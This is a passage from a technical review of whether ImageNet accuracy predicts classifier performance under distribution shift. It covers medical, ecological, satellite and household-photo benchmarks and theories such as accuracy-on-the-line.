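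A flat trend can mean that a task is already solved. Almost any network gets 99% on handwritten digits, for example, so a better one can score only slightly higher. Four of the six datasets therefore came from Kaggle, a site that hosts data competitions. If competitors had scored well above all 19 networks on a dataset, there was still room to improve.

The slope in the table is the gain on the task for each extra point on ImageNet, with every score rescaled to 0–100. It is calculated only from the 14 networks that score above 70% on ImageNet. Kendall's tau is calculated from each network's published scores.

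| Task | Classes | Slope above 70% | Tau, all 19 networks | Tau, 14 networks above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 15 | 0.11 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
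| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The ImageNet ranking partly holds across the full list of networks, mostly because AlexNet and the smallest mobile networks do badly everywhere. Among the 14 stronger networks it barely holds, for reasons that differ between tasks.

**Camera traps** are automatic cameras that photograph passing animals, often at awkward angles. The networks' scores differ by almost ten points, far more than the sampling margin of about 0.7 points, so the disagreement with the ImageNet ranking is real. ConvNeXt-tiny, third on ImageNet, comes first with 78.5%. VGG-16, a 2014 design with 73.4% on ImageNet, comes second with 75.9%, while EfficientNet B4, the ImageNet leader, scores 73.5%. Progress on this task has continued, with a large CLIP model reaching 83.4% after fine-tuning with extra data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

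**Eye disease.** Clinicians graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4, and the score measures agreement with their grades, penalising larger errors more. The 14 networks all score between 0.913 and 0.930. Stronger changes of colour and geometry in the training images raised the score by about 0.03, almost twice that range. However, Fang and colleagues measured this gain on the competition's hidden images and the range on their own held-out ones. With larger images, more augmentation and extra training data, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 on the hidden images, slightly ahead of the much deeper ResNet-152 at 0.890. The winning team's best single network scored 0.927, so ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 still had considerable room for improvement.

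**Proteins.** This task has the steepest slope, even though its microscope images of cells look very different from ImageNet's photographs. DenseNet-121 still came first with only 74.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and the competition's winning entry was also built on it. The three vision transformers did much worse than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet accuracy.

**Melanoma.** The ranking of networks depends on the measure used. Fang and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mark. When they used accuracy instead, the order was closer to ImageNet's. But AUC is the more useful measure here, because only 8.8% of the images show melanoma and a program that always answered "harmless" would be 91% accurate.

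**Cassava leaves.** VGG-13 scored highest of the 14 networks, with 89.0%, although it has the lowest ImageNet accuracy. The networks scored within three points of each other and the margin of error is about one point, so many are effectively tied. The competition's winner reported a similar tie among EfficientNet B4, a MobileNet and a vision transformer, which all scored between 88.8% and 89.5%. Combining them gave 91.3%.

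**Satellite images.** Every network with ImageNet accuracy above 60% classified at least 98.5% of the satellite images correctly. This is the only task where the trend is probably flat because accuracy is close to its maximum, and the ranking means little here.

As with architecture, data augmentation that raises ImageNet accuracy does not always help on practical tasks. Fang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with two augmentation methods, AugMix and RandAugment. Both raised ImageNet accuracy, but only RandAugment helped on the camera-trap and eye-disease images. Using RandAugment again during fine-tuning usually helped further, but extra augmentation did little for two small vision transformers.

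### Why the two studies disagree

The range of ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Kornblith and colleagues' 16 networks scored from 71.6% to 80.8%, so all of them would count among Fang and colleagues' stronger networks, yet their ranking on ImageNet still matched their ranking on the transfer tasks almost perfectly.

The number of classes is a more plausible explanation, since the practical tasks have 2 to 28 classes and most of the web datasets have far more. In Tuggener and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet's ranking broke down as classes were removed. Fang and colleagues respond that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, yet they found a strong correlation on it with their own procedure. This is only one counterexample, but it shows that having few classes isn't enough by itself to destroy the ranking after fine-tuning. The training sets in the two studies were similar in size,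 and a network's number of parameters predicted its accuracy on the practical tasks no better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

Image size remains a possible explanation. Kornblith and colleagues gave each network images of the size it was designed for, such as 299 pixels across for Inception v4. Fang and colleagues used 224 or 256 pixels throughout, even for networks designed for larger images, such as EfficientNet B4 and Inception-ResNet v2. These two networks did worse on the camera traps than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. The CIFAR-10 check can't settle this, because its images are so small that enlarging them adds no detail. Fang and colleagues also used downloaded weights, whose training recipes varied, though Kornblith and colleagues had found that recipes matter much less for fine-tuning than for fixed features.

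Fang and colleagues think that the origin of the images matters most. The practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the web datasets are, according to a standard measure that compares a network's features for two image collections. They suggest that a large enough model trained on enough web images will do well on almost any test set taken from the web, because it has effectively trained on similar pictures. This is not guaranteed for images of retinas or cell cultures.

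The explanation fits the contrast between the two studies better than the results on the six tasks. The cassava leaf images are ordinary photographs, but the ImageNet ranking fails on them and holds up better on the protein images. As with Tuggener and colleagues' museum beetles, a dataset's resemblance to ImageNet is a poor guide to whether the ranking will hold.

### Newer models on ecological images

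*BioBench* extends the comparison to newer models, such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, on nine ecological tasks. These include identifying species in camera-trap frames and dried plant specimens, recognising individual beluga whales, and classifying the behaviour of animals filmed by drones. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and BioBench performance is 0.55 across all 46 models, but 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.65) among those above 75% on ImageNet.

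Its author, Samuel Stevens, converts these figures into a 22% chance that the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy is worse on the ecological tasks, and 30% among the stronger models. His formula, (1 − ρ)/2, is correct for Kendall's tau, but these are Spearman correlations. The conversion used above for normally distributed scores gives about 31% and 36%.

Training data accounts for some of the changes in order. BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model trained on images of living things, scores 80.0% on ImageNet to AIMv2's 86.7%, but it averages 41.7 on BioBench's nine tasks to AIMv2's 36.9. BioBench uses only fixed features, and Kornblith and colleagues found that in this setting small differences in training recipe could ruin the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy. Fine-tuning might bring the order closer to ImageNet's.

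### Chest X-rays and other medical images

The most direct medical test is *CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021), which trained 16 architectures, both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It scored each by its average AUC over six tasks, such as detecting fluid around the lungs. The rank correlation between this score and ImageNet accuracy was 0.08 from scratch and 0.06 with ImageNet weights.

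With only 16 architectures, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.5. That range includes a moderate relationship but excludes one as strong as the 0.96 that Kornblith and colleagues found.

The two near-zero correlations also have different causes. With ImageNet weights, the AUCs ranged only from 0.853 to 0.866, each with a confidence interval of about ±0.013. These networks were nearly tied, so there was hardly any order for ImageNet accuracy to predict. The networks trained from scratch did differ. Inception v3 scored 0.866 and MobileNetV2 0.814, a gap of 0.052 with a confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.063. Size predicted their order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between number of parameters and AUC, although within a family the largest version was barely better than the smallest.

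Ke and colleagues noticed that EfficientNet, MobileNet and MNASNet, whose designs came partly from automated searches for high ImageNet accuracy, tended to do worse than the older ResNets and DenseNets. They suggested that the searches had overfitted to ordinary photographs. The evidence is mixed, because when the networks start from ImageNet weights, an EfficientNet has the highest AUC.

Pretraining raised AUC by about 0.015 on average, slightly more than the difference between the best and worst pretrained networks. Ke and colleagues also removed the final blocks of four pretrained networks, leaving about a third of their parameters on average, without a significant loss of performance. The removed layers evidently mattered more for distinguishing 1,000 kinds of object than for reading X-rays.

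Newer medical comparisons are smaller and show the same near-ties. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) compares four ImageNet-pretrained networks on dental X-rays. DenseNet-121 came first, ahead of EfficientNet-B0, which is more accurate on ImageNet. But all four scored between 0.971 and 0.979 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

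A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that ImageNet findings about which architectures are well calibrated also carried over poorly to four biomedical datasets. A hospital that relies on a network's confidence would have to check calibration on its own images.

### Pretraining on images closer to the task

Pretraining on medical or satellite images might matter more than architecture, but the results are inconsistent. In *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning*, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays scored 0.937 on the dental images, against 0.979 for the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet. Chest and dental X-rays show different anatomy at different scales.

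*From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports similar results across several kinds of scan. Pretraining helped when it used the same kind of scan as the final task, but a different kind could give worse results than ImageNet. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) is more favourable to medical data. Across more than 20,000 models, trained on combinations of 15 source datasets, nine architectures and 11 medical tasks, it found that public medical datasets could beat ImageNet as a starting point.

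*Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?* (2025) compares networks pretrained without labels on a large collection of satellite images with networks pretrained the same way on ImageNet. Pretraining on satellite images gave no consistent advantage across six tasks, nearly all of which used images from the Sentinel-2 satellites.

### Household photographs from around the world

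Photographs of the same kinds of object, taken with the same kind of camera, can still differ by country. A stove or a toothbrush may look quite different in Burundi and in Sweden, and most photographs on the web come from Europe and North America. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 trained models on two sets of household photographs. DollarStreet has about 38,000 images in 96 classes from 54 countries, and GeoDE (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) has 61,940 images in 40 classes from six world regions.

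Richards and colleagues matched the classes of both datasets to ImageNet's and scored the models without fine-tuning them. The table gives the slope of the line they fitted to the accuracies on each test set, and an approximate Kendall's tau calculated from the line's r².

| Test set | Gain per ImageNet point | r² of the line | Approximate tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
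| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Richards and colleagues emphasise that models have improved two to three times as fast on the ImageNet variants as on photographs from homes around the world. But judging by r², ImageNet accuracy predicts the order of models on DollarStreet about as well as it does on ObjectNet, and better than on drawings. The gaps between models shrink, so a ten-point lead on ImageNet becomes a lead of about five on DollarStreet.

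Some of that shrinkage may come from how the classes were matched. A vision transformer that scored 23.5% on DollarStreet scored 76.8% after Richards and colleagues retrained only its last layer on other DollarStreet photographs. Much of that 53-point gain probably came from learning which names DollarStreet uses, because it is too large to come only from learning how objects look in other countries. Loosely matched names would shrink every model's lead, as random label errors do.

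Differences between regions are harder to explain in this way. The models do best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa. For ResNets, the gap averages 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. For the best CLIP model, the gaps are 17.0 and 6.5 points. The study's revised version, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024), shows the gap on DollarStreet growing from 5.4 points to 19.1 as ImageNet accuracy rises. Accuracy improved for both regions, but almost twice as fast for Europe.

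A model with a higher ImageNet rank is therefore usually better in African homes too, though the improvement is smaller than in European homes. If accuracy rose by the same proportion in both regions, the gap in percentage points would still widen, so a growing gap doesn't prove that newer models are more biased in relative terms. On GeoDE, ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the size of the gap at all.

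Neither larger models nor more training images closed the gap. Of five common robustness methods, only AugMix narrowed it on both DollarStreet and GeoDE, by one or two points. Retraining the last layer on DollarStreet cut the gap on that dataset from 17.1 to 5.5 points. It also cut the gap on GeoDE, which was not used for retraining, from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

### Choosing a model for a new task

ImageNet rank is most useful for ruling networks out. Either AlexNet or SqueezeNet, the two weakest networks on ImageNet, came last on each of Fang and colleagues' six tasks. Among networks with ImageNet accuracy above about 70%, a higher rank is good evidence of better performance on photographs of objects like those on the web, but weak evidence of better performance on images collected in a clinic, a laboratory or a forest.

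Choosing a network by its ImageNet rank alone often lowers the score only slightly. On five of the six tasks, EfficientNet B4, which ranks first on ImageNet, scored 0.6 to 0.9 points below the best network for the task on a 0-to-100 scale. On the satellite images, though, that gap means almost twice as many mistakes, and on the sixth task, the camera traps, the gap is five points.

Results on other practical tasks are a better guide than ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues found that considering a network's average score on the other five tasks alongside its ImageNet accuracy improved predictions for every task except the satellite images. ConvNeXt-tiny came first on three tasks and second on two. A network that has done well on several unrelated applications is a sensible first choice for a new one, even if others rank above it on ImageNet.

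The next step is to fine-tune a few models from different families, with equal tuning effort, and compare them on the measure that matters in practice. The comparison needs several splits of the data into training and test images, because the ranking from a single split can be misleading. *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification* compares five architectures on images of growths in the gut. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, came first on a single split with 97.2% accuracy, but EfficientNet-B3 came first on average over five splits.

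Formulas that predict the best starting weights without fine-tuning aren't yet reliable enough to replace it. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on eight medical tasks, using ResNet-18 models pretrained on different datasets. The predicted rankings agreed poorly with the order after fine-tuning, and they changed when the sample of training images changed slightly. The order after fine-tuning also depended on whether the researchers measured accuracy or AUC.

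## Why the order of models survives many shifts

On ImageNetV2 every network lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their order hardly changed. Several theories try to explain why the order can survive such large drops. Each makes assumptions about the images or the classifiers, and the order should break down where those assumptions fail.

### Older bounds limit the drop but not the order

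The older theory of distribution shift, called domain adaptation theory, limits how far a classifier's accuracy can move between two data sources *D* and *D′*:

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

Here *d* measures how different the sources are. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two sources give to the same event. "The classifier is right" is an event, so its probability, the classifier's accuracy, cannot differ between the sources by more than *d*.

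The bound allows every classifier's accuracy to change by up to *d* in either direction. If *d* is 0.1, classifier A with a score of 78% could end up anywhere from 68% to 88%, and classifier B with 80% anywhere from 70% to 90%, so either could win. B is certain to stay ahead only if it leads by more than 2*d*, or 20 points. AlexNet lost 12.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so *d* is at least 0.125 for that shift, and the bound does not guarantee that any lead under 25 points will survive. That is nearly the whole accuracy gap between AlexNet and PNASNet. Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds imply no trend within the permitted range, whereas real classifiers follow a precise one.

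By the same arithmetic, a classifier within 2 points of the best before the shift is still within 2 + 2*d* points of the best afterwards. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a related result for the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best. In an experiment that did not involve ImageNet, more than 80% of the set's members remained after the researchers modified 6% of the data. A good model therefore tends to stay good under a small shift, but the result does not determine the order within the leading group.

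### Better at every level of difficulty

The simplest argument about order supposes that a new test set contains the same kinds of image in a different mix. Let *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) be the probabilities that classifiers A and B correctly label an image of difficulty *t*, and let *p*(*t*) be the density of images at that difficulty. If *b*(*t*) ≥ *a*(*t*) for every *t*, then

$$\text{acc}_B - \text{acc}_A = \int b(t)\,p(t)\,dt - \int a(t)\,p(t)\,dt$$

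$$= \int \big(b(t) - a(t)\big)\,p(t)\,dt \;\ge\; 0$$

because nothing under the last integral is negative. The proof assumes nothing about *p*, so no change in the mix of difficulties can put A ahead. The size of B's lead is free to change, since it is an average of B's advantage over whatever images the test set contains. If B is better only on moderately hard images, a test set of easy ones will show a tie.

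The condition is also necessary, because if A is better at even one level of difficulty, it will score higher on a test set made entirely of images at that level. ImageNet-A, whose photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, is close to such a test set.

"Difficulty" can be any way of sorting images into types, as long as each classifier has the same chance of success on a given type in both test sets. This assumption is less plausible for sketches when a network was trained on hardly any.

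Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, tested whether more accurate classifiers do at least as well on every image. They saved networks at many stages of training and tracked how often the networks classified each image correctly as overall accuracy rose. For a significant share of images in standard datasets, including ImageNet, this rate fell over some range of overall accuracy. In one photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate networks detected a football, which made them less likely to predict the label.

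Ambiguous labels don't explain every case in which a better network does worse on an image. Kaplun and colleagues used a fine-tuned CLIP model to remove images with doubtful labels from the CINIC-10 test set, then kept the 100 images per class on which training did the most harm. On these 1,000 images, networks that improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 got about 20 points worse, while networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on both sets. So better networks can do worse on individual images, but producing a reversal this large took deliberate selection. In an ordinary mix of images, a better network does better on more images than it does worse on.

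### One skill per classifier

Recht and colleagues proposed a more specific model that also accounts for the straight line. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a single skill value *s* and labels an image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

To find the classifier's accuracy, note that Φ(*s* − τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable *z* is at most *s* − τ, or equivalently that τ + *z* ≤ *s*. The sum τ + *z* is itself normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Hence

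$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Write this down for two test sets, apply Φ⁻¹ to both and eliminate *s*. The result is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

which is a straight line on the probit scale. Its slope is always positive, so the order never changes. Harder images lower the whole line, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens it.

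Suppose, for example, that the variance is 0 in both test sets, so all images in a set are equally hard, and that two classifiers have skills of 1 and 2.

| Mean difficulty | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98% | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 84% | 34 |

The stronger classifier stays ahead on the hard set, and its lead in percentage points more than doubles, although the gap on the probit scale is 1 in both rows. It makes a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one on the easy set and a third as many on the hard set, so its advantage shrinks by that measure.

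The formula fits the ImageNetV2 results closely. Setting its two constants from AlexNet and PNASNet alone gives a slope of 0.94 and an offset of −0.305. With these constants, it predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%, and 62.0% for VGG-19, which scored 61.9%. Even for Fisher vectors, a method without a deep network, it predicts 25.3% against a measured 24.1%.

Recht and colleagues warn against taking their model as "the true explanation", even though it fits well. They chose the normal curve largely for convenience, and other simple curves give the same kind of line. The model treats skill as a single number, so two classifiers that tie on one test set should tie on all of them, but zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet-101 tie on ImageNet and are almost 40 points apart on ObjectNet. Kaplun and colleagues prove that the model also rules out images on which better networks do worse, but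 such images exist.

### Two skills can reverse the order

To see what changes when a classifier has more than one skill, suppose that classifiers recognise objects partly by shape and partly by background, that the two skills add together, and that every image has a difficulty of 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at shape | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Skill at background | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy when both count | 84% | 93% |
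| Accuracy when only shape counts | 50% | 31% |

B leads by 9 points when backgrounds are informative and trails by 19 when they aren't. No one could predict this reversal from the first pair of accuracies alone.

A small shift does not reverse the order, however. If the background is worth a fraction *w* of what it was, A's total skill is 1 + *w* and B's is 0.5 + 2*w*, so B stays ahead until the background loses half its value. A third classifier with 1.5 for shape and 2.5 for background would beat both at any value of *w*. A ranking can therefore survive because newer networks are better at everything, or because the shift was too mild to reveal their different strengths. ObjectNet's random rooms were meant to make backgrounds much less useful, and the order of Barbu and colleagues' six networks still broadly held, which fits the first explanation for networks that far apart in skill.

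### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from how often two classifiers are right about the same images, which, unlike skill and difficulty, can be observed directly. It defines the dominance probability as the share of images that the weaker classifier gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. If classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, this share would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. For pairs drawn from 66 of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, it was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for 76% of the pairs. It also fell as the difference in accuracy grew. Evidently, a stronger network gets right most of the images that a weaker one does, and some others as well.

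Their other assumption limits the shift. Take any three classifiers and the images on which they split in a particular way, for example the first two right and the third wrong. If such images make up a share *p* of the old test set and *q* of the new one, then

$$(1-\delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

must hold with small constants. Images that all three get right, or all three get wrong, are exempt, because a change in their number moves all three accuracies equally. A test set can therefore be much harder than the old one and still count as close, which the total variation distance would not allow. Across 274,560 such splits, Mania and Sra found that ImageNet and ImageNetV2 satisfy the condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

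From these figures we can work out when a shift cannot reverse the order of two networks. B's lead over A equals the share of images that only B gets right minus the share that only A gets right. Suppose B leads by 10 points on ImageNet and the dominance probability is 3%, so the shares are 13% and 3%. For a pair, the constants ν₁ and ν₂ count twice, because a third network may be right or wrong on each of these images. The 13% can then fall to no less than 8.0% and the 3% can rise to no more than 5.7%, so B stays ahead. If B leads by only 5 points, the same limits are 4.5% and 5.7%, so A could overtake B.

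Mania and Sra prove that if the dominance probability is zero for every pair of classifiers and the two test sets are close in this sense, any three classifiers must lie near a straight line. For accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle classifier can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. When they allowed dominance probabilities of up to 5%, a numerical search put the limit at 8.4 points.

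Both assumptions are needed. If the three classifiers made independent mistakes, their accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on a test set as close to ImageNet as ImageNetV2 is, which would reverse the order of the two weaker ones. If the classifiers were perfectly ordered but the shift were unlimited, their accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%. The two stronger classifiers would tie and the order would otherwise hold, but the accuracies would no longer follow the line.

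The theorem allows far more scatter than researchers have observed. On the probit scale, every classifier in the ImageNetV2 study lies within about a point of the fitted curve. Mania and Sra suggest that the close probit fit might be a coincidence that comes from the classifiers being near the theorem's limits, and they show that two straight line segments fit almost as well. For CIFAR-10 and its repeat collection, the condition on the shift holds only with δ₂ = 1.7, which is too loose to give a useful limit, yet the accuracies still follow a tight line. The theory thus gives a reason why the broad order survives, but not why the trend is so precise.

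It also leaves open why the classifiers are so alike. Kaplun and colleagues found a clue on CIFAR-10 when they compared how networks' predictions on each image changed as accuracy rose. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch behaved much more like a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than like a pretrained ResNet-18. Training data seems to matter more here than architecture. That fits Mania and Sra's guess that CLIP departs from the line on ImageNetV2 because it is unlike earlier classifiers.

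### Shifts that keep the shape of the data

Miller and colleagues' theory describes the images themselves, in a very simplified form. There are two classes, and an image is a list of *d* numbers, **x**. The lists for one class are spread around an average **μ** and those for the other around −**μ**, following a normal distribution whose covariance matrix Σ records how far and in which directions they vary. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. With weights θ, its accuracy is

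$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}}\right)$$

The fraction is the strength of the signal divided by the size of the noise. Now let the new images have average α**μ** and covariance γ²Σ. The fraction changes by the factor α/γ whatever the weights are, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

All linear classifiers lie on one rising line, and their order is fixed.

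Miller and colleagues also let the averages move by an amount β in a random direction, in a setting where the noise has the same size σ in all directions. The distance from the line is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

With 95% probability, the square root is at most 0.27 for 100 numbers and 0.009 for 100,000. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weights chosen beforehand, so it has about the same small effect on every classifier. The argument fails if someone picks the direction to fool particular classifiers. It also fails for a classifier pretrained on data that contains information about the shift. Such a classifier may lie above the line, as CLIP does on drawings.

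The order of models can change when the covariance changes in shape as well as size. In another invented example, classifier A uses a feature with average 1 and standard deviation 1, and B uses a weaker but less variable feature with average 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1.

| Test images | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 98% |
| Noise in proportion to each feature's variation | 76% | 92% |
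| Equal noise in both features | 76% | 58% |

Adding noise in proportion to the existing variances, here doubling both, preserves the order of A and B. Adding equal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both obscures B's weak signal and puts A ahead.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images vary much more in some directions than in others. With Gaussian noise of the same strength in every direction, CIFAR-10 accuracy explained 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images. With Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the images, it explained 93%. The proof covers only linear classifiers, though in the team's simulations nearest-neighbour methods and random-feature models followed the same linear trend.

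Deep networks are nonlinear, but their last layer is a linear function of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined those features in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to new images as it classifies them, without using their labels. Before adaptation, networks with 92–95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 scored anywhere from 10% to 50% under Gaussian noise. After adaptation, the line relating the two accuracies explained nearly all of the variation, up from 39%.

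Adaptation with a method called TENT changed the features in the way that Miller and colleagues' condition requires. Kim and colleagues measured how well the class averages on clean and noisy images pointed in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same. Adaptation raised this figure from 0.69 to 0.99, and the equivalent figure for the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. The slope calculated from the change in scale was 0.75, and the measured slope was 0.78. Kim and colleagues don't claim to fully explain why adaptation has this effect, but it means that a ranking on clean images can be uninformative for the networks as trained and informative after adaptation.

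### A separate curve for each set of features

Different architectures compute different features, so they need not share a line. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, studied linear classifiers that all use the same features and a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. They let the amount of training data, the strength of the penalty, the noise in the labels and the quantity that training minimises all vary. In the limit of many features and training examples, they proved, the error on new data depends only on the error on the original data. If the new data vary only in directions that the training data covered, the relation is

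$$\tan(\pi\, e_{\text{new}}) = \sqrt{k}\,\tan(\pi\, e_{\text{old}})$$

where *e* is the error rate and *k* is larger when the new data depend more on features that the classifier learned poorly. With *k* = 4, errors of 10% and 20% become 18% and 31%. The curve is almost indistinguishable from a straight line on the probit scale.

This could explain why tuning and longer training moved Miller and colleagues' networks along the line instead of off it. The theory also allows one architecture to overtake another, because each set of features has its own *k*. LeJeune and colleagues trained several networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits and tested them on a harder set. The networks followed different curves, and the theory fitted every network well except ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2 the curves of most architectures nearly coincide, which the theory permits but does not predict.

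The result depends on measuring performance by errors. In simulations, LeJeune and colleagues found no such fixed relation for the logistic and hinge losses, which training commonly minimises and which also depend on how confident a classifier is. Anyone who expects a ranking to carry over should therefore compare classifiers by accuracy on held-out images rather than by validation loss.

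## Shifts on which higher accuracy does not carry over

Theories that explain why model rankings stay stable all assume something about the shift, for example that it weakens every feature in proportion. Researchers have found datasets that violate such assumptions and have deliberately built others that do. Nearly all of these cases use a reference dataset other than ImageNet. Typically, researchers train networks on images from some hospitals and check whether the best network there is also the best at a new hospital. These comparisons test the general claim that the better model stays better, but are only indirect evidence about ImageNet rankings. The clearest reversal with ImageNet as the reference is still fine-tuned CLIP, which gained almost ten points on ImageNet but lost accuracy on drawings and household objects.

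### Tumour tissue from a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients. The task is to classify whether a small patch contains tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another. Hospitals stain their slides differently, so a network can learn staining artefacts that predict the label at one hospital but cause errors at another, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains.

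Miller and colleagues trained many networks from scratch and compared their accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals with their accuracy at a new hospital. Networks with 95% accuracy on the held-out patches scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital.

Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the spread, which remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation either. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably but didn't remove it. The spread may also arise because patches from one hospital look alike, so a network that handles the new stain badly gets thousands of them wrong together. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, accuracies on the new data became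 more scattered.

How much the ranking changes depends on which networks are compared. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 944 networks on the same task, from old designs to vision transformers, and held out two hospitals separately. The rank correlation between reference accuracy and accuracy at the held-out hospital was 0.81 for one hospital and 0.48 for the other. By the conversion used earlier for normally distributed scores, about four in five pairs of networks keep their order at the first hospital and about two in three at the second.

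### Noisy pictures and wildlife cameras

In Miller and colleagues' experiments, the other clear failure of accuracy to carry over is on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The *r²* between accuracy on clean and noisy images is 0.44, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.46, so roughly one pair of networks in four changes order. When the noise has the same covariance as the images, about one pair in eleven does.

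In their simplified theory, a ridge penalty made classifiers more robust because it discourages large weights on the weak features that noise swamps first.

On wildlife camera photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow one line relating reference accuracy to accuracy under shift, and networks trained from scratch follow another, so reference accuracy can't be used to rank networks across the two groups. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a network for cameras in new places. That explanation would also fit the satellite images, which are all taken from above and on which both groups follow the same line. The line for the wildlife photographs also depends on the weight decay used in fine-tuning.

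### Choosing models by accuracy can hide a reversal

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, reported several real datasets on which higher reference accuracy goes with lower accuracy on new data. They argue that other studies miss such cases because researchers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one with the highest reference accuracy. If doing well on new data requires giving up some reference accuracy, this selection discards the versions that would do best on new data before anyone tests them.

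Suppose, as an invented example of how higher accuracy can fail to carry over, that two networks each combine two independent clues, the object's shape and its background. Using either clue alone, the weaker network would be right 84% of the time. On the new images, the background is uninformative.

| Weight on background (shape = 1) | Weaker network, reference | Weaker network, new images | Stronger network, reference | Stronger network, new images |
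|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 81% | 98% | 91% |
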